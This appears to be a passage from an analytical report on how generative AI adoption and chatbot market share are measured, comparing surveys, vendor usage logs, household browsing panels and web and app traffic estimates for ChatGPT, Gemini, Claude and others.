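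Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use specific AI technologies, such as text analysis, speech recognition or image generation. Across the EU, the share using at least one was 8% in 2021 and about the same in 2023, then 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The 2025 survey added an entry for generating pictures, video and sound, which may have raised that year's figure slightly. Denmark, which Nielsen counted among his laggards, was above 35%, as were Finland and Sweden, while Romania, Poland and Greece were below 10%.

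Eurostat also asks what firms use AI for, which gives an independent check on the change in the American question. Only 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services, a fifth of the share that used it for any purpose. If the ratio is the same in the US, where 7% of firms used AI in production at the time, about 34% of American firms used it for some purpose, twice what the Census Bureau found even with its new wording. Bick and colleagues think the Census figure is still too low. A list of eight technologies reminds people of software they had forgotten or had not thought of as AI, while a single general question does not. The Census question also covers only the last two weeks. Leaving out American firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, hardly narrows the difference.

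### Placing Americans on the curve

These figures can be used to estimate where the United States is on Rogers's curve, as journalists often try to do. In Stanford's summary, 62% of adults under 65 use generative AI, and about a quarter of those users, or about 15.5% of all adults under 65, are active every day. If all adults under 65 are the ceiling, any use has passed the 50% line and the newest users belong to the late majority. Daily use is just short of the 16% line, so the newest daily users are still early adopters.

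Multiplying the two figures is meaningful only if they come from compatible surveys. The 62% comes from the RPS. Stanford gives the quarter as a round summary figure, but it fits the RPS, in which 12.1% of adults in August 2024 and 8.9% in November 2024 had used generative AI every day of the previous week. Those shares are roughly a quarter and a fifth of users.

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports much higher daily use than the RPS. Its figure is 24%, made up of 8% who use chatbots about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. These daily users are half of all chatbot users. Pew's figure is higher even though its sample includes over-65s, who use chatbots less. The most likely reason is the wording of the question. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day but not at weekends would answer "about once a day" to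 Pew. The RPS question covers the previous week, so she would be counted there as using it on some days. Verasight's daily figure, 26%, is close to Pew's.

Changing the ceiling also changes the groups. For each figure, the table shows the share of eventual adopters it represents and the group the newest users would belong to.

| Measure | Share of adults | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 90% | Ceiling 70% |
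|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use (RPS, 18–64) | 62% | 62%, late majority | 69%, late majority | 89%, laggards |
| Every day (RPS and Stanford, 18–64) | 15.5% | 15.5%, early adopters | 17%, early majority | 22%, early majority |
| Any chatbot use (Pew, all adults) | 49% | 49%, early majority | 54%, late majority | 70%, late majority |
| Daily chatbot use (Pew, all adults) | 24% | 24%, early majority | 27%, early majority | 34%, early majority |

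The finding that overall use has reached the majority while daily use is still confined to early adopters holds in only one column and under only one definition of "daily". If the ceiling on adoption is below about 97%, daily use moves into the early majority.

A 70% ceiling for any use looks too low. If growth depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of people yet to adopt, as Rogers reasoned, it should slow as adoption nears the ceiling. With a 70% ceiling, growth in the RPS should have been about a third slower between August 2025 and May 2026 than in the year before. It should have been about 8% slower with a 90% ceiling and about 3% slower with a 100% ceiling. It was about 3% slower. Chance could easily hide the difference between 90% and 100%, but a drop of a third would have been hard to miss. However, the products improved during those months, which could have sustained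 growth for a while even near a low ceiling. Verasight's survey also suggests that 70% is too low. Only 22% of adults said that they never use AI tools, so 78% were already users by the loosest threshold.

Many people may use generative AI without needing it every day, so daily use has its own ceiling, which nobody has estimated well. If half of adults under 65 eventually find a daily use for it, the RPS figure of 15.5% means daily use has reached 31% of its ceiling, well into the early majority. In Verasight's survey, 48% of the people who did not use AI said they had found no use for it, the most common reason, and only 3% mentioned the cost.

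## Usage logs and household browsing records

Unlike repeated surveys, a vendor's records can show whether last year's users came back, because its servers store every message an account sends. Market-research firms can learn some of this through tracking software that people agree to install on their home computers. With such records, researchers can follow the same accounts or households for years and compare the behavior of people who joined in the third year with that of people who joined in the first. The main drawback of a vendor's records is that they don't cover what its users do with rival products.

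### How researchers sampled ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, analysed OpenAI's records. Six of the seven authors had ties to OpenAI, and the seventh was David Deming of Harvard, one of the economists behind the RPS.

"How People Use ChatGPT" is based on two main datasets. The first is a complete record of how many messages each consumer account (Free, Plus or Pro) sent per day since ChatGPT's launch, without the messages' content. The second contains one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025.

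Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then a small OpenAI model labeled each message using a fixed set of questions, such as whether it seemed to be part of somebody's job. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a request like "10 more" is unclear without context. To check the labels, the team had people and the model classify the same public conversations, and their labels largely matched.

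The sample excludes under-18s, logged-out users, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The most important omission is probably the business, enterprise and education plans. When a company buys licences and its staff move over from their personal accounts, their work messages disappear from the data, so the share of work messages falls even though nobody has stopped using ChatGPT for work.

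### Use per person

By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Chatterji and colleagues grouped accounts by sign-up quarter and tracked daily messages per weekly active user. Earlier groups consistently sent more per user than later ones, and the number rose over time in every group.

The average number of messages per active user can rise just because light users quit. Suppose 100 people join, and half send ten messages a day while the other half send one. The average is 5.5. If all the light users quit, it rises to ten, although nobody is using the product more. A better test is the total number of messages from each group of people who joined around the same time, because those who quit count as zero. Messages from the first users fell somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and by mid-2025 were higher than ever.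 The people who stayed had therefore more than made up for those who left, though Chatterji and colleagues do not report how many left.

They attribute the growth partly to better models and partly to users gradually finding new uses for them. The timing suggests that better models mattered more, at least for the first users. Those users sent fewer messages in the months after they signed up, and their usage recovered almost two years later, when OpenAI had released several stronger models. If practice were the main cause, their usage should have risen in those early months.

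OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has newer figures for people who joined much later. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI sampled one in a thousand of the accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. The data stop at the end of May, so only accounts opened by about the end of November can have reached six months. The doubling is weak evidence, because the number of tasks a person has ever tried cannot fall. The 50% rise in messages is more informative, and suggests that people who joined three years after the launch still increased their use. However, OpenAI doesn't make clear whether inactive accounts count as zeros. If they don't, the figure has the same flaw as an average per active user.

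### What people ask for

The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Most of the change in share came from existing users, who began sending a larger proportion of personal messages. The work share among the earliest users fell almost exactly as it did among all users, though later sign-up groups sent a somewhat higher share of personal messages.

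OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. The October 2026 version covers a million messages a month up to September 2026 and uses the same classifier instructions. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), who went through every file for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
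|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Sent by users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Sent by users aged 18–24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| Sent by users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

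These numbers do not continue the series in the 2025 paper, because OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample and restated earlier months (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Joining the two series would show work use recovering from 27% in June 2025 to 32% in September 2026, but that increase may be due entirely to the change of method.

The fall in programming also partly reflects what OpenAI counts. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved from the chatbot to the API and to coding agents. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026) probably underrepresents technical and business use because it leaves out Codex. A programmer who stopped pasting code into ChatGPT and now gives Codex whole tasks uses generative AI more than before, but she almost disappears from these data.

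### Sex, age and country

Early ChatGPT users were mostly men. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users whose first names were clearly typical of one sex had masculine names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. This method leaves out people with less clear-cut names. For its Signals data, OpenAI accepts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one sex. The split also varies widely by country, with women's names well ahead in Brazil and Poland and men's in Pakistan and Mali.

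Users are also getting older, although young people still dominate. People aged 18 to 24 sent 31% of messages in September 2026, while people over 65 sent less than 3%, even after tripling their share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages sent by people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points within a year. All of these shares cover only people who gave their age.

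As Rogers would predict, the first users were an unusual group, and later ones so far look more like the population. The evidence on countries is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, but growth rates tend to be higher when the starting level is low. If use rises from 1% to 5% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, use has grown faster in the poor country, but the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 35.

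OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. In one quarter, the Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th and Japan from 43rd to 35th. These rises are weak evidence for OpenAI's later statement that the adoption gap is closing, because ranks do not show how far apart countries are.

### Anthropic's records of Claude use

Anthropic measures this gap with its AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that use is proportional to population. In the September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. In the next edition, India was among the five countries with the most total Claude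 use because of its large population. National income still explained most of the differences in use per person between countries. Those differences had not shrunk, although American states were becoming more alike.

Programming makes up a much larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues point out that about a third of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming, compared with only 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. The first figure covers only work conversations and the second covers all messages, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Each vendor's logs cover only its own customers, and neither company's customers represent everyone who uses generative AI.

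The March 2026 edition, which Anthropic (2026) subtitled *Learning curves*, looked at differences between early and late users. The sample was a million conversations from the Claude website and Anthropic's API during one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on the website, down from 24% three months earlier, and more people were asking about sports, products and home repairs. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* relays Anthropic's explanation that this is an ordinary adoption curve, in which later adopters bring a wider range of requests. But Anthropic also found that coding was moving from the website to the API, which would make the remaining website traffic look more varied even without new users.

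People who had used Claude for at least six months also got successful answers more often than newer users. According to the marketing-news site PPC Land, the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, the model and the user's country. Anthropic attributes the difference to people learning to use Claude well. The same result would appear if people who got poor answers gave up before six months, or if the most capable users signed up first. One week of data is not enough to separate these explanations, and the RPS had the same problem with its experienced users.

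For the June 2026 edition, *Cadences*, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations in enough detail to show hourly patterns. *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that about 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and nearly half were at weekends. The share is higher on ChatGPT, where about two-thirds of messages are unrelated to work, though the two companies classify conversations differently. Anthropic also linked the records to a survey of nearly 9,700 users. Noqta's *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports that the workers who automated the most with Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The survey covered only people who already used Claude, so it cannot show what non-users or former users think.

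### First visits from home computers

Records from outside the vendors avoid some of these problems. The media-measurement company Comscore gives American households free software and similar rewards in return for recording every website they visit on their home computers. For *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Blank, Schubert and Zhang used the 2021 to 2024 records, which cover devices in more than 200,000 households. They kept only households that had been active for at least six months of 2021 and had gone online at least once after ChatGPT's release, and removed computers labelled as work machines. They weighted the remaining households to match American internet users by income and age.

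Blank and colleagues date a household's adoption from its first recorded visit to the ChatGPT site and count it as an adopter from then on, even if it never returns. They chose this rule because a household that stops visiting the site may have moved to the phone app or to another company's chatbot. In Rogers's terms, the rule measures trial rather than adoption.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 |
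|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 15.3% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues call this a growing "generative AI divide". The gap between high- and low-income households widened from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points in a year, and the gap between young and old widened from 7.8 to 13.5. But the income gap shrank when measured as a ratio. High-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT in late 2023, and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The ratio between young and old stayed at about 2.2 or 2.3.

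The gap between two groups can also widen in percentage points when both follow the same S-curve but one starts later. It grows until the leading group nears the steep middle of the curve, then closes. Low-income households reached 13.3% in late 2024, a level that high-income households had passed between late 2023 and mid-2024, so they were six months to a year behind. Older households were more than a year behind young ones. The lagging groups might catch up or level off at a lower rate, and data that end in 2024 cannot show which.

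The panel can also be used to check OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT more over time. Across all households, ChatGPT took up 0.14% of browsing time in late 2023 and 0.40% a year later. Dividing by the share of households that had ever used it gives about 1.5% of an adopting household's browsing time in 2023 and 2.5% in 2024. Households that stopped using ChatGPT still count as adopters, so the rise does not come from light users dropping out.

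The most original part of the study is its prediction of who would adopt. Blank and colleagues used browsing records from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, to calculate how much time each household spent on sites where a chatbot could do most of what visitors come for, such as homework help, reference and job-search sites. By late 2024, 20% of the highest-scoring third of households had used ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the lowest-scoring third. The link held among households of the same age, income and city. This is decent evidence for relative advantage, and it involves less hindsight than rating generative AI on Rogers's five attributes today. Some hindsight remains, because the economists based their list of chatbot abilities partly on what people had been using Claude for.

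Blank and colleagues track ChatGPT rather than all chatbots, which they justify partly by noting that most panelists who used another tool had tried ChatGPT first. They do not give the percentage. If it is high, a household's first ChatGPT visit is close in time to its first use of any chatbot, and ChatGPT adoption is a good proxy for chatbot adoption. The finding does not show whether households kept using ChatGPT. A family that tried it in 2023 and switched to Gemini in 2024 is still counted as a ChatGPT household. The pattern up to 2024 also may not hold for people who start later, when they have more well-known chatbots to choose from.

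All these levels underestimate total use. In Pew's February 2024 survey, 23% of adults said they had used ChatGPT, about twice the panel's rate around that time. The panel misses use on phones and office computers. That missed use must be large, because the panel counts a household as soon as any member visits the site on the family computer, which should have made its rate higher than a rate for individuals.

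### Why user counts are hard to compare

Companies also announce their own user counts, and journalists quote these far more often than they quote any of the studies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

An app's monthly user count is always at least as high as its weekly count, and the gap grows as people return less often. Suppose 100 people each open an app on one day a month, spread evenly over four weeks. The app has 100 monthly users but only 25 weekly ones. If the same 100 people open it every day, both counts are 100.

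ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini had about 1 billion monthly users. Because a service has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, ChatGPT was ahead on either measure, but the size of its lead is unknown. If half of Gemini's monthly users opened it in a given week, ChatGPT had 2.4 times as many weekly users, and if nine in ten did, it had 1.3 times as many. Growth rates are safer to compare because each company is measured against its own past. ChatGPT grew from just over 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025 to 1.2 billion 14 months later, or nearly 60% a year, compared with 54% for Gemini. By these counts, neither was clearly outgrowing the other.

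Adding the two figures would double-count the many people who use both. Even a single company's figure can count one person more than once. Chatterji and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts logged-in users by email address, so someone with a work account and a private one is two users. It counts people who don't log in by browser cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a device, so one person with a phone and a laptop can also be two. OpenAI's growth figures don't all cover the same users. ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two were logged-in users only, while the 700 million in July 2025 included people who weren't logged in.

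Duplicate accounts can change where ChatGPT seems to be on Rogers's curve. Chatterji and colleagues put 700 million weekly users at nearly 10% of the world's adults. At that ratio, 1.2 billion is about 17%. If every adult will eventually use ChatGPT, that is just past the 16% line between early adopters and the early majority. If one account in ten is a duplicate, the figure is 15%, and ChatGPT is still in the early-adopter stage.

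## Web and app traffic: vendors' shares of chatbot use

Several market-research firms each use a single method to estimate traffic for all the main chatbots, so their figures are easier to compare across brands than the vendors' own user counts. The best known are Similarweb, which is strongest on websites, Apptopia, which covers apps, and Sensor Tower, which covers both. By mid-2026, journalists were using such estimates to report that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the chatbot market, but another estimate, from September 2026, put its share at about four-fifths.

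### How the firms estimate traffic

Like Comscore, the firms track the browsing or app use of a panel of people and scale up the results to the whole population. If 2% of panel members in a country with 50 million internet users open Gemini in a month, the simplest estimate is a million Gemini users. The firms also adjust for differences between the panel and the population, and those adjustments are mostly trade secrets.

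Similarweb anonymously records the browsing of a panel of millions of internet users, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a 2026 study by the OECD's AI policy team. Similarweb also uses public information and visitor statistics that some website owners share with it. Sensor Tower recruits its panel through its own phone apps, whose users agree to share data on their activity without identifying details, according to the company's *Responsibly Sourced Data*. It then combines this data with information from app stores and other suppliers.

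Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) identified two of the apps as ActionDash and StayFree, which show people how much time they spend on their phones. People who install a screen-time tracker are probably not typical phone users. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) lists stayfocusd.com, the home of a browser extension that blocks distracting sites, as the most visited "utilities" website in the world. The most likely explanation is that the panel has too many people who use such tools and that the adjustments don't fully correct for it. This would distort the chatbots' shares only if people who monitor their screen time differ from other people in which chatbots they use.

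The marketing agency Graphite checked some of Similarweb's estimates for Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. Its chief executive, Ethan Smith, compared the estimates for eight websites with the owners' own records, month by month. The median correlation was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.46. Correlation shows only that two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always half the true figure would still score 1. Smith had no app records to compare. He did add up Similarweb's estimates of ChatGPT users in September 2025 and got about 902 million, roughly in line with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI announced. But his total mixes weekly app users with monthly website visitors, and it includes 310 million people on iPhones and only 133 million on Android. Most of the world's smartphones run Android, so the app estimates deserve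 less trust than the web ones. (Smith also discloses that his agency benefits if AI traffic looks large.)

### Visits, sessions and users

Similarweb and Sensor Tower count website visits in much the same way. A visit ends after 30 minutes without activity. An app session lasts while the app is open and in use, with no 30-minute rule for combining sessions. If a student asks a chatbot questions at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, that is one visit in a browser but can be three sessions in the phone app if she opens and closes it each time.

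User counts don't show how often people come back. A student who uses a chatbot once a month counts as one monthly user, and so does a student who uses it every morning. Measurement firms call these people unique visitors on the web and active users in apps. Sensor Tower's True Audience measure combines a brand's website visitors and app users, counting each person once even if they use both. Avoiding this double counting matters more than it used to, because 12.6% of American users of AI assistants used both an app and a website in the last quarter of 2025, more than twice the share in early 2024.

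### Web visits

Most published market shares are shares of web visits. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT at about 76% of worldwide visits to generative AI sites in June 2025 and about 53% in May 2026. Gemini rose from under 9% to more than a quarter over the same period, and Claude from about 2% to almost 9%. Momentic, a marketing agency, has the best available longer series, a monthly table of Similarweb's estimates for seven chatbots. Its *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) agrees closely with Similarweb's own figures for May 2026.

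| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 12.0% |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 6.9% |

The other four are DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. ChatGPT reached its lowest share, 53.7%, in May 2026, and Gemini reached its highest, 28.6%, in June. Unlike Rogers's curve of cumulative adopters, which can only rise or level off, market share can fall. Gemini's share tripled within a year and then fell for four months in a row.

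ChatGPT lost share without losing much traffic. Its site had between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026. From October 2025 to October 2026, its visits fell 2%, from 6.17 to 6.05 billion, while visits to all seven sites grew from 8.43 to 10.68 billion. ChatGPT would have needed about 7.8 billion visits in October 2026 to keep the 73% share it had a year earlier. Over the same year, Gemini grew from about 1.2 to 2.6 billion visits and Claude from 0.2 to 1.25 billion. Their combined gain was larger than the total increase across the seven sites.

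The shares could have moved this way without anyone switching, if newcomers started with Gemini or if ChatGPT users kept their habits and added Claude. Visits can also stay flat because people move from the website to the phone app. OpenAI's count of weekly users, which includes the app, rose by about half between October 2025 and September 2026. Like repeated surveys, visit counts show only the net effect of people arriving and leaving.

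Visits to individual brands also change abruptly. Visits to Claude doubled from 290 million in February 2026 to 614 million in March, stayed near a billion from May to September, and then rose 24% in October. Some abrupt changes only reflect how visits are counted. In September 2026 Microsoft began moving Copilot's website to a new address, so a count based on the old address shows traffic falling by 52% in October. Momentic's count, which includes both addresses, was flat.

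### Three measures of market share

A chatbot's market share depends heavily on what the measuring firm counts. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figure for ChatGPT at the end of May 2026 as 46.4% of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate for September 2026 of more than 81%, which combines website visits with app sessions.

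| Measure | Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, app and web (Fortune, from Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits (Momentic, from Similarweb) | September 2026 | 57.4% | 25.6% | 9.8% |
| Web visits and app sessions (EconoTimes, from Graphite) | September 2026 | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from their different dates. ChatGPT had 53.7% of web visits in May, so its shares of users and visits that month differed by about seven points.

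Most of the remaining difference comes from how often people visit. ChatGPT's website had 493 million unique visitors in September, Gemini's 313 million and Claude's 119 million. The visitor counts of all seven sites add up to about 1.03 billion, of which ChatGPT had 48%, close to Sensor Tower's 46.4%. But ChatGPT's visitors came 12 times that month on average, compared with about 8.5 times for Gemini's and Claude's, so ChatGPT's share of visits was higher, at 57%. Similarweb and Sensor Tower use different panels, so it is reassuring that their figures nearly agree when both count users.

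Phone apps show the same difference in intensity. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) found that ChatGPT's monthly app users were the most likely to return on a given day, with Claude's slightly ahead of Gemini's. Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's report, puts monthly time per user at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT has 55% of the three brands' combined users and, if those averages hold for all users worldwide, 71% of their combined minutes.

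The jump from 57% to 81% comes from apps. Graphite estimated 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September, 61.35 billion of them on ChatGPT. Similarweb's web visits for the same six come to about 10.2 billion, of which ChatGPT had 5.9 billion. Subtracting them leaves roughly 66 billion app sessions, and ChatGPT had about 55 billion of those, or 84%. The 81% is therefore an average of 58% on the web and 84% in apps, with apps counting more than six times as heavily. (The subtraction assumes that Graphite used the same web estimates, which is likely because its data also come from Similarweb.)

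App sessions add up more easily than web visits because the 30-minute rule doesn't apply to them. Even if three app sessions counted as one web visit, though, ChatGPT's combined share would still be about 76%. The larger uncertainty is whether ChatGPT really has 84% of app sessions, because Graphite could not check the app estimates behind that figure. Those estimates probably also miss much of Gemini's use, since people can use it in Google's search app, Gmail and Google Docs without opening the Gemini app.

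Vendors' shares also depend on which products are counted. Momentic leaves out Meta AI, which people mostly use inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and the big Chinese assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao. Adding them would lower every share in its table. Dropping Copilot, as Graphite does, raises ChatGPT's web share by only half a point. Leaving out DeepSeek matters more when comparing Graphite's own estimates over time. Its late 2025 estimate, which put ChatGPT at 89% of sessions, covered five chatbots and did not include DeepSeek. According to Sensor Tower (2026), DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Some of the drop from 89% to 81% may therefore come from adding DeepSeek to the list.

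Another widely quoted series, from Statcounter, relies on tracking code placed on other companies' websites and does not measure chatbot use. It put ChatGPT's share at 80.5% in September 2026 and 51.6% in October. Momentic reasons that Statcounter is counting the people who click through from a chatbot to another site. Perplexity, which is built around links to sources, has 15% on that measure but 0.8% of web visits, while Claude has 2.3% on that measure and 11.7% of web visits. A change in how a chatbot displays links can therefore change Statcounter's shares even if people use the chatbot as they did before.

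### Adding up Sensor Tower's users

Sensor Tower's 46.4% share for ChatGPT seems to mean that fewer than half of all chatbot users used it. This can be checked with the underlying user numbers, which The American Bazaar reported, because dividing each brand's users by its share gives the total that the share is based on.

| Brand | Monthly users | Share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 2.37 billion |
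| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | 2.39 billion |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | 2.38 billion |

All three give a total of about 2.4 billion. It could be the number of different people who use any chatbot, or the sum of every brand's users, which counts someone who uses three chatbots three times. If it were the number of different people, the brands' shares would add up to well over 100%, since many people use more than one. The three largest shares add up to 84%, and no other brand reaches 5%, as one would expect if the total were the sum of every brand's users.

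Sensor Tower's definition supports this reading. *State of Web 2026* says True Audience removes the overlap between one brand's app users, mobile visitors and desktop visitors, but does not mention removing the overlap between brands. The company's press release describes ChatGPT's share as a measure of "unique users". These users are unique within each brand, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean unique across the whole market.

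The total number of chatbot users must therefore lie between 1.1 billion, if everyone who uses any chatbot also uses ChatGPT, and 2.4 billion, if nobody uses more than one. If users averaged 1.5 brands each, there would be about 1.6 billion of them, and ChatGPT would reach roughly 70%. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* cites Sensor Tower data showing that brands' users overlap, as people with the ChatGPT app are more than twice as likely to use Claude as the general population.

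The estimate for Gemini may also be too low. Sensor Tower estimated 662 million app and web users in May 2026, while Alphabet counted 950 million monthly users of the app alone in July. With 900 million Gemini users in May, ChatGPT's share would have been about 42%.

### Use by brand in Pew's survey

A survey can show how a share of people differs from a share of a total, because it asks each person about every brand. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of American adults who ever use each chatbot. Its figures come from the February 2026 survey, in which 49% said they used chatbots at all.

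| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Grok | Claude | Character.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 44% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 18–29 | 61% | 30% | 17% | 14% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 55% | 34% | 22% | 17% | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 50–64 | 37% | 20% | 19% | 13% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The first row adds up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 chatbots, close to the 2.69 platforms in the PYMNTS surveys. ChatGPT reaches 44 of every 49 chatbot users, or 90%. It is also correct to give its share as 38%, which is its 44% divided by the 116% total, the method Sensor Tower appears to use.

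Pew's figures also include chatbot use that web traffic misses. Copilot is the third most used chatbot in the survey but had only 1.1% of American web visits in October 2026, because most people use it inside Windows or Microsoft's office programs. Meta AI does not appear in Momentic's ranking. Use of these two chatbots also varies least with age. Adults under 30 are only 1.4 times as likely as those over 65 to use Meta AI, compared with about three times for ChatGPT and ten times for Claude (though the Claude ratio is imprecise because it rests on a figure of only 1%). Chatbots built into software people already have seem to reach late adopters sooner than those people must look for. However, Pew's question covers anyone who ever uses a product, so someone who once tapped the Meta AI button in WhatsApp may have said yes.

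### Shares among phone apps

ChatGPT's share also fell in Apptopia's data, which cover only apps. Fortune (2026) reported that it dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% over the same period, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, rose even more, from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok looks much smaller in other sources. It had 3.5% of web visits in January 2026, and in Pew's survey a month later, three times as many Americans used Gemini. Grok could be stronger in apps than on the web, but Apptopia's estimate is high enough to need confirmation from a second panel.

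Similarweb's app estimates for the United States, by contrast, show Gemini falling further behind ChatGPT. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that Gemini's monthly app users there grew by 31% in a year, while ChatGPT's grew by 87%. Meta AI's grew by 435% and Claude's by 349%, both from smaller bases. Similarweb's and Apptopia's figures may both be right if Apptopia's are worldwide, because Similarweb also found that Gemini's app audience grew faster than ChatGPT's worldwide.

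Looking at only web or app traffic can be misleading, as in Perplexity's case. Its web visits fell by 60% in the year to October 2026, the fastest decline of any chatbot in Momentic's ranking, but its American app audience had grown by 94% in the year to May. It is also the only one of the seven with more app users than web users in the United States, so at least some of the lost web traffic may be people who moved to the app.

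### Differences between countries

Worldwide shares average over countries that differ widely. In the United States, ChatGPT had 62.9% of web visits in October 2026, Gemini 16.5% and Claude 14.8%. The table gives Momentic's September shares for some of the other countries it covers.

| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 68.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
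| Australia | 66.6% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| Brazil | 65.1% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 55.6% | 35.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Vietnam | 46.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Italy | 43.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Russia | 43.6% | 13.7% | 4.5% | 32.1% |
| China | 17.7% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 73.2% |

ChatGPT leads in 16 of the 18 countries that Momentic lists besides the United States. The exceptions are Italy, where Gemini is slightly ahead, and China, where the figures exclude Doubao and other domestic assistants with more users than DeepSeek. A vendor's worldwide share can change even if its share in each country stays the same, because use grows faster in some countries than in others. Suppose ChatGPT has 63% of visits in one country and 47% in another with equal traffic, for a combined share of 55%. If traffic in the second country triples and nothing else changes, the combined share falls to 51%.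 Gemini gets 12% of its visits from the United States and ChatGPT 19.5%, so growth outside the United States tends to help Gemini.

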